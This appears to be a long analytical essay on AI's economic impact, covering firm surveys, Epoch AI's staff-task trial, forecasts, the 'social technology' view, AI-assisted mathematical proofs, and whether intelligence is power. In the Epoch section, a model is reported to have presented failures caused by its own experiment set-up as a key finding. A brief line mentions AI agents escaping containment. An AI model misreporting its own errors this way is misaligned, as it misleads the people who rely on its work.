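*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what firms have gained from AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. Staff at these banks know who the respondents are, whereas paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

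Across the four countries, an average of 69% of firms were using AI. Yet 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The Census Bureau found something similar for jobs. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. The rest were split almost evenly between those that had grown and those that had shrunk. Profits have not changed much either. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

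Executives who reported no effect may have missed a small one, because sales per employee go up and down for many reasons and few executives could detect a gain of half a per cent that built up over three years. Yotzov and colleagues note that other researchers have found large gains in particular jobs, such as customer support and writing. Those gains may be real and still not show up in a firm's total, because the jobs are a small part of the business or the time saved goes into something that doesn't raise sales. But the survey does rule out the idea that AI had transformed most firms by the end of 2025.

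The same executives expect larger gains over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4%, or 2.25% in the United States. That is more than Acemoglu expected over ten years, although he was estimating total factor productivity. It is only about 0.5% a year, or 0.75% for the American firms. The forecasts also leave out companies that don't exist yet, which is a serious gap if AI works best in new firms.

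### AI on the job at Epoch AI

One possible reason for the small gains is that AI's work still needs a lot of checking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own staff's jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

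*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them.

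Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. This gap is good evidence for Narayanan's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

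Eleven tasks at one organisation can't represent the whole economy, but the trial suggests why AI's effect on productivity could stay small for a while and then grow quickly. If a model gets 80% of a job right, somebody has to find and fix the other 20%, which can take nearly as long as doing the job. Once the model gets everything right, the employer can hand the job over. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If models are close to doing many other tasks this reliably, the flat productivity figures of 2025 are a poor guide to those of 2028.

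### What economists expect

The largest study of expert opinion on the question is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average.

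Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the programming jobs that take that person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

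On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%. Yet the median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% in the five years to 2025. The table shows what each group of experts expected for the late 2040s.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth in the rapid scenario | 80% range in the rapid scenario |
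|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

Even if machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist expects growth to be only about one percentage point higher some fifteen years later. By 2050 that would make the American economy 25% larger than in the main forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the survey that the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, which would itself hold back output.

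Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned how very capable AI would affect the economy. Experts who agree about how capable AI will become can still expect very different rates of economic growth.

The survey is a useful record of what economists think, but it adds less to the case for slow adoption than it appears to. The reason they gave most often for modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electrification, cars and personal computers did. Their forecasts are thus largely the same historical argument expressed as numbers. If AI differs from electricity in a way that matters, many of the 69 could be wrong for the same reason. The sample may also be biased, because the researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but people who spend eight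 hours on a survey about AI may still differ from those who ignore it.

The forecasts are also going out of date quickly. By METR's measure, public models had roughly matched the programming part of the slow scenario by November 2026, four years early, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs.

A rise of one percentage point is also larger than it sounds. Britain's growth rose by 1.8 points over most of a century during the industrial revolution. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect a little over half that increase within about 25 years, and the AI experts expect considerably more than 1.8 points. Britain started from much slower growth, so its proportional change was far larger. Still, the comparison is relevant when the survey is cited as evidence that AI can't match the industrial revolution.

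### Where adoption has been fast

More than a billion people use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. Edison had far fewer customers four years after he opened his power stations. This shows that people can take up AI without waiting for new equipment or much training. But wide use doesn't mean that people have changed how they work, and much of their use is unrelated to work.

Software offers stronger evidence against the slow forecast, because AI has sped up a kind of reorganisation there. Companies often keep old programs, as factory owners kept their steam shafts, because they still work and replacing them is expensive and risky. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in eleven days, with one engineer supervising.

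GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

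These cases undermine any general rule that replacing old systems must take years. They are also close to ideal for AI, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and a computer can run both and compare the results. Nobody loses a department, and customers don't have to learn anything new. In contrast, an insurer that wants to redesign its claims process has no working version of the new process to test against, and the people whose jobs would change can object. The rewrites may still help the insurer, because outdated software is one reason such a redesign is expensive.

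### Whether a late effect must be a small one

The evidence on adoption doesn't limit how large AI's effect will eventually be. Farming took thousands of years to spread and still ranks among the most important technologies. Factory electrification, the doubters' favourite example, also spread slowly, but it ended with one of the fastest rises in productivity in the history of American manufacturing. The doubters can still point out that electricity never permanently raised the growth rate of the whole economy, but that is unrelated to how slowly electric motors spread.

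Slow adoption makes a large effect harder to see. Suppose AI eventually doubles what the economy can produce. If the gain arrives over ten years, it adds about 7% a year to growth, which would be obvious. Over forty years it adds about 1.7% a year, and over a century only 0.7%, which is easy to mistake for a good run of ordinary growth. A modest growth forecast for the next 25 years is therefore compatible with a very large effect, if the gains continue after the forecast ends.

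The forecast of decades also depends on people doing the reorganising. Hanson doubts that AI could do it any time soon, and for now the results of Epoch's trial support him, because reorganising a firm takes the kind of open-ended judgement that the models were worst at. Models are improving so fast that they may overcome this weakness within a few years, but that would not by itself remove licensing laws, union contracts or hospitals' fear of being sued. These limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor place outside the AI system, are the most durable part of their case.

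New companies can avoid many of the obstacles. Much of the gain from electric motors came when owners built new factories designed for them, and a new firm today can likewise plan its work around AI from the beginning. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more than older ones. They also note that Americans have been starting businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate since 2021, and at a still higher rate since early 2025. Nobody has shown that AI is the cause. But if AI's largest effects come through new firms, surveys of existing firms will show those effects late, perhaps only when the existing firms begin to lose customers.

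The doubters have good evidence for their view of the near future outside software. Most businesses don't yet use AI, most of those that do had noticed no gain by the start of 2026, and the best models still fall short of an ordinary employee's standard on Epoch's tasks. Someone who predicts a transformed economy by 2030 has to explain how all of that will change in about three years, including in industries where laws or customers limit the speed of adoption. The forecast that the transformation will take several decades is much less secure, because it depends on AI spreading like technologies that could not help with their own adoption. If, by the end of 2028, AI has raised productivity at the executives' firms by well over the 1.4% they predicted, change will already look faster than the comparison with electric motors implies.

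## Whether AI is a mind or a way of using human knowledge

How quickly AI spreads depends partly on whether it is a tool or a mind. People have to reorganise their work around a tool, whereas a mind might do some of the reorganising itself. People who expect AI to rank with farming usually see it as a new kind of mind. Some social scientists answer that today's models are better seen as a way of using what people already know. Some philosophers go further and doubt that any computer program can understand anything. The two doubts often appear together but have very different implications for AI's rank.

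### Models as social technologies

In *Science*, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist argue that it is a mistake to think of large AI models mainly as intelligent agents. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), compares the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy.

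A cultural technology changes how knowledge passes from one person to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. A social technology, in the sense used here, also summarises what many people know or want, so that they can act together without each of them knowing all of it. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories all over the world use less of it. Their managers can respond to the price without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

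Other social technologies work in much the same way:

| Technology | What it draws on | What people get | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | What buyers and sellers know about needs and costs | A price | Harm to outsiders, such as carbon emissions |
| Election | The opinions of millions of voters | A result | How strongly people felt, and why |
| Bureaucracy | The details of individual lives | Categories and statistics | Whatever doesn't fit the form |
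| Large AI model | Text, pictures and video that people have made | An answer to a request | Rare cases, and where a claim came from |

These summaries are "lossy". Like a compressed photograph, they leave out detail that nobody can recover from them. Losing that detail can do harm. Farrell and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks steered the economy by a few key statistics and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building.

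A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing to estimate which words are likely to come next, and ends up with a compressed record of the patterns in that writing. A model can rework texts, for instance by summarizing a long report, while a library catalogue only helps people find them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on letters that thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgement of workers who rated the model's answers during training. Shalizi (2025), the statistician in the group, calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

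The political scientist Henry Farrell still held this view in the autumn of 2026. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) summarises an interview, published on 3 November, in which he doubted that AI would transform society quickly. He argued that earlier industrial revolutions took decades and that AI is more a technology for recombining existing knowledge than an agent of open-ended discovery.

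### Whether a social technology can rank with farming

Farrell and colleagues say that calling AI a social technology "increases rather than decreases" its potential impact. They point out that print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as both causes and effects. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a "category error" to treat models as self-motivated agents in the making, but add that AI may turn out to be very important. They describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". On this view, AI would continue one of the greatest changes in history rather than start a new one.

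Classifying AI as a cultural technology gives little indication of how important it will be. Wikipedia is also a new cultural technology, and Farrell and colleagues give it as an example of one whose effects may be limited. Writing, another cultural technology, began largely as a way of keeping accounts and had far greater effects. Someone could have correctly described it as merely a way of using what people already knew, without any idea how much it would matter.

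The view could still lower AI's rank if it meant that AI can spread knowledge but never add to it. The gains would then stop growing once everyone who could use the knowledge had it, which would be a level effect. Farrell and colleagues stress that people have to keep innovating, or there would be nothing worth imitating. They also worry that people who produce information and companies that distribute it have opposed interests. If AI companies profit from journalism and research without paying for them, there may be less of both for future models to learn from.

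But spreading knowledge can also speed up the search for more of it. Farrell and colleagues note that modern science grew out of new cultural technologies in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including coffee houses, fast mail, journals and peer review. Crafts thought the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention, and these institutions were arguably part of that method. So a social technology can help raise the growth rate even if it produces no new ideas itself.

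AI may also matter in ways that growth figures miss. Farrell and colleagues expect its cultural consequences to be wider and deeper than its effects on productivity, which would make it more like printing than steam. Their view is therefore a good reason to distrust stories about machines taking over from people, and some reason to expect slow change, but no real reason to rank AI low.

### The Chinese room and Boden's doubts

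The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined that he, knowing no Chinese, was locked in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program, however good, can never be enough to produce understanding.

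Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer succeeds. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought an artificial machine might also understand if it had the brain's causal powers, but he argued that a program alone does not supply them.

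Even if Searle was right, his argument doesn't limit what AI can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. If the room could diagnose illness as well as the best doctors, its patients would recover as often as theirs, whether or not anything in it understood medicine.

Margaret Boden's doubts bear more on AI's consequences, because they concern performance. Boden, who wrote about AI for half a century, saw nothing that ruled out human-level general AI in principle, but in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) she doubted that anyone would achieve it in practice. One obstacle was that people usually see quickly which of the many things they know are relevant to a problem, and AI researchers had found this ability very hard to reproduce. In a 2018 essay for the magazine Aeon, she added that computers have no needs, so nothing matters to them.

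AI's lack of needs is a reason to doubt that it will pursue ambitions of its own. It is a weaker reason to expect AI's effects to be small, since steam engines had no needs either and their owners decided what to use them for. A more practical worry is that AI may misjudge what is relevant. In Epoch AI's trial, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented failures caused by its own set-up as a key finding. But models have become much better at finding what a problem requires, at least in mathematics.

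### Problems nobody had solved

Farrell and colleagues predicted in 2025 that models would be most accurate in the situations that are most common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Researchers can test this prediction with unsolved mathematical problems, which are new in the strict sense that no text contains their answers.

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and says that the "zeros" of a particular function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 17.4 million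 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day, using several checking programs. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), they had to determine whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it could be relying on a bug in Lean. These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why.

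Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture concerns two numbers that can be calculated from a square table. If the top row of the table is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look almost the same, but the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts. For a 100-by-100 table, a standard method finds the determinant in about a million steps. The fastest known methods for the permanent take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* rows, which for 100 rows is a number with 31 digits.

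The conjecture says that no formula or procedure built from additions and multiplications can find the permanent in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*^50. The new bounds show this as follows:

1. Any fixed power *n*^*k* can be written as *e*^(*k* log *n*).
2. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as *e*^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), where *c* is some positive constant.
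3. As *n* grows, (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows log *n* multiplied by any constant, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

OpenAI's proof has 5/4 instead of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but enough. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that since the late 1970s, computer scientists had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the central open question of their field.

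So the prediction about new situations has failed in mathematics. Farrell's description of AI as a way of recombining knowledge is harder to test. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. It also depends on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people had translated into Lean. Mathlib is a good example of a social technology, and Claude's proof would have been much harder without it.

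Other proofs look more original. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She complained that the paper was horribly written and its citations were often irrelevant, but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness".

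Mathematicians disagree about who deserves the credit for such work. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which says, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. This is close to Farrell's view. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers discussed an earlier case, OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture. He noted that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

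Gowers's distinction is useful because human mathematicians also build on earlier work. AI has already gone beyond recombining knowledge if that means rearranging what people know without adding to it. If the term also covers inventing a new code to settle the Unique Games Conjecture, it covers much of what people normally call discovery, so it isn't much of a limit.

### How much the proofs depend on people and checking

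Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, accepts that the Riemann proof is "truly, genuinely amazing", but argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that it is less important than it seems. This is partly because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have produced the proof alone.

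That is probably right about this proof. Quanta also says it needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. But those other results weaken Marcus's argument. According to Torres, Quanta reports that OpenAI's model produced most of its hundreds of October results from a single prompt each. An expert's guidance may still determine whether AI can solve the very hardest problems, but AI can now solve many important ones without it.

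Marcus has a better argument, which is that the software Lean can check whether a proof is right, but nothing equally reliable exists for a business plan. This matters a great deal for a system that is often wrong. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. If its attempts are independent, it has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean will identify it. A manager with 500 business plans, five of them good, has no such way to find the good ones.

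Marcus compares the proof with the victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was impressive but led to little else. To Claude, the comparison seems unfair. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas models of the same general kind as those behind the proofs also write software and draft reports. They don't do all of this equally well, so Marcus may still be right that success in mathematics is a poor guide to success elsewhere.

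Marcus (2026) had been less sure in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, written after OpenAI's October release. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (training examples that computers produce). OpenAI had published too little about its method for anyone to tell. If the second explanation is right, it is a problem for Farrell's view, because a model that learns from millions of machine-made proofs has learned from something other than a record of human culture, even if people invented the rules.

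Others object that the proofs are no use if nobody can follow them. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't meet this standard. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and was worth taking seriously only because of the Lean code. A proof that nobody understands does teach mathematicians less, but as with the Chinese room, it can have consequences without being understood. Many papers prove that something is true if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and their conclusions now hold whether or not anyone understands why.

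The lack may also be temporary. The results OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through it, and one of them called its implications "staggering". Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the 17.4 million lines to take years.

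### Which claims have failed, and who has changed position

Several doubters made claims about AI's limits that turned out to be wrong:

- In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.
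- In September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, as Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls. An AI model helped to prove it 26 months later.
- In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything. The discussion led to a bet, in which he took the side against AI writing a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

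People who expected AI to succeed eventually were often far too cautious as well. Häggström notes that days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

Litt changed his mind outright, and so did Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues thought it wildly implausible that AI would take over without clear warnings first, such as AI agents escaping containment and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He now says "the wild prophecies have come true". He scorns people who respond to each new achievement by saying that of course AI can do that, then naming something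 it can't do yet.

Marcus has only partly changed his position. In 2024 he objected to the suggestion that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. He now accepts that AI helped prove it but denies that the result has much general importance. Aaronson's complaint partly applies to him. But Marcus also predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and that prediction has held up well so far.

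Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, kept to her view. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do and how researchers could measure its abilities better. Alison Gopnik, the psychologist among the social-technology authors, also kept to hers. Her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (July 2026) uses three stories, about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone soup, to explain what AI still can't do. In the stone soup tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to supply all the real ingredients, much as Farrell and colleagues think AI companies use other people's work.

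Mitchell and Gopnik wrote their articles before the proofs of October and November, so the articles can't show how either would respond to the proofs. LeCun was wrong about the table, but he still thinks language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, which is why he left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

The people who changed their minds had mostly doubted that AI could do some particular thing, and then saw it done. Those who haven't changed their minds mostly doubt that AI is the same kind of thing as a human mind. No proof of a theorem could settle that question, which makes their view harder to refute with events like those of 2026, but much less useful for predicting what AI will do.

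## How much more intelligence can accomplish

Suppose AI does turn out to be a new kind of mind, and one that can out-think the best human specialists. Some doubters would still expect it to change the world slowly, because thinking is only part of what gets things done. Their slogan is that intelligence is not power, and the argument behind it runs like this:

1. Most large changes need experiments, materials, money, permission and cooperation as well as good ideas.
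2. More intelligence does little to make any of these quicker or easier to get.
3. So even very able AI will change the world at a pace that other things set.

Nearly everyone accepts that large changes need more than ideas. Engineers already know how to make steel with clean hydrogen, for instance, but few plants do it yet. People disagree about how much extra intelligence would help with the other things such changes need.

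### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by power

In their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. They offer no measure of intelligence because they don't think it forms a single scale. Since AI is one of the tools people use to extend their abilities, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

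In an April 2025 podcast quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan called power a property "both of the AI system and the environment" and added that people control the environment. An AI system with access to a bank account, for example, has more power than an identical system without one. The slogan *Intelligence Isn't Power* later became the title of his interview with Ezra Klein in October (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026). They discussed whether AI is an "alien mind" or close enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to guide us.

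Narayanan's slides describe three kinds of limits on what people can do. Chess players are limited by computation, since they can't examine enough positions. Writing is limited by the task itself, perhaps because an essay can only get so good. Medical research is limited by what is known so far. Faster computing directly removes only the limit in chess, and Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like chess.

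Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that no amount of thought removes. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to make our ancestors the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, so people will improve as their tools do. Alexander's point shows that better forecasting may be possible, but not that there is much room for it in elections, which a scandal nobody knows about yet can decide. Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is not normal technology*, argues more generally that they understate AI's impact, though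 it accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical.

Weather forecasting is a clearer case of a task that itself limits what intelligence can accomplish. Weather is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by about a thousand. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question on such grounds whether even an arbitrarily intelligent machine would have nearly unlimited power. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong replied that people also cope with weather by preparing for whatever comes. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is still controllable. This is a strong reply if power means the ability to modify one's environment, since a better roof can help more than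 a better forecast.

Cooperation is hard to get by thinking alone. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work with you. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Patel says, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

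But Trevithick's example weakens the case for ranking AI low. He had almost no power himself, yet high-pressure steam engines later gave steam its strongest effect on productivity. Patel also argues that Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick. His essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that one brilliant AI system would take charge of the world, but little reason to doubt that millions of them would change it. One reply to Patel adds that thousands of nearly identical copies could cooperate in ways that human geniuses don't.

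### Kelly's objection to a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things and worse at others, because engineers can't make one design best at everything.

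*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a more recent philosophical version of this view. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that any single number used to measure this ability would be arbitrary.

Intelligence probably has no single scale, but that matters less than Kelly thinks. Running, jumping and throwing don't form one scale either, yet an Olympic decathlete beats nearly everyone at all ten events. An AI system could likewise be better than people at everything that matters for designing drugs, even if squirrels outdo it at some other mental tasks. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from CITP, the Princeton centre that Narayanan now directs, also found Kelly's case unconvincing.

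Kelly doubts that AI will become superhuman, but he ranks it as high as its keenest supporters do. He compares it with industry, noting that after 200 years no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Machines transformed human life anyway, and Kelly ends his essay by predicting of AI that "No invention before will match its power to change our world".

Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2017 he found no sign that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, but METR's figures for software tasks now show very rapid growth. He also asked why human intelligence might not already be the maximum, but at least in mathematics it was not.

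Kelly's attack on what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, has lasted better. He says that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary facts aren't there. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

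Simulations don't fully solve this problem. Kelly points out that a simulated cell can run faster than a real one only by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check whether the missing part mattered by testing real cells, which can't be sped up in the same way. Engineers routinely leave details out of their models of bridges without harm, but they understand bridges much better than anyone understands the human body.

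### A new drug, from target to approval

Better reasoning would help some stages of drug development much more than others, and a candidate drug can fail at any stage. Researchers first choose a target, such as a protein that drives a disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. They test the compound on cells and animals. Doctors then give it to people, first to a few to check that it is safe and later to many more to see whether it works. Finally, a regulator decides whether to approve it.

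The approximate times in the table come from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist.

| Stage | What takes the time | What better reasoning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Learning what causes the disease | Find links in existing evidence and suggest decisive experiments |
| Finding a compound | Work on chemicals and cells, sometimes days or weeks per experiment | Reduce the number of experiments |
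| Animal tests | Months or more | Drop weak candidates before testing them |
| Human trials | Often years, or decades for long-term effects | Supply drugs that fail less often and work better |
| Approval | Rules and the regulator's review | Provide clearer evidence |

Reasoning can directly shorten the early stages, and it could also save a lot of time later by preventing failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human trials take six years for each drug and one drug in five succeeds. A company that tests one drug at a time will wait thirty years on average for a success. If better reasoning raises the success rate to one in two, the average wait falls to twelve years, even though each trial still takes six.

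The company could also test twenty drugs at once. Even at the old success rate, it would have about a 99% chance of at least one success within six years, if the drugs succeed or fail independently. But it would need twenty times the patients and money at the same time, and more intelligence doesn't directly supply either.

More effective drugs would also need smaller trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. Raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts that number from 400 to 25. But even a small trial has to run until the benefit appears, and one that gives the drug to only 25 people would almost certainly miss a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand.

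The drug example supports the doubters on how long each trial takes, but less so on the total time, much of which may be spent on drugs that don't work.

### Amodei's case for fast medical progress

Amodei agrees with the doubters about most of these obstacles. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

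- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery take their own time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments delay useful inventions. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and even elevators.
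- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing needs a minimum of energy.

He still predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. That progress could end most cancer and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

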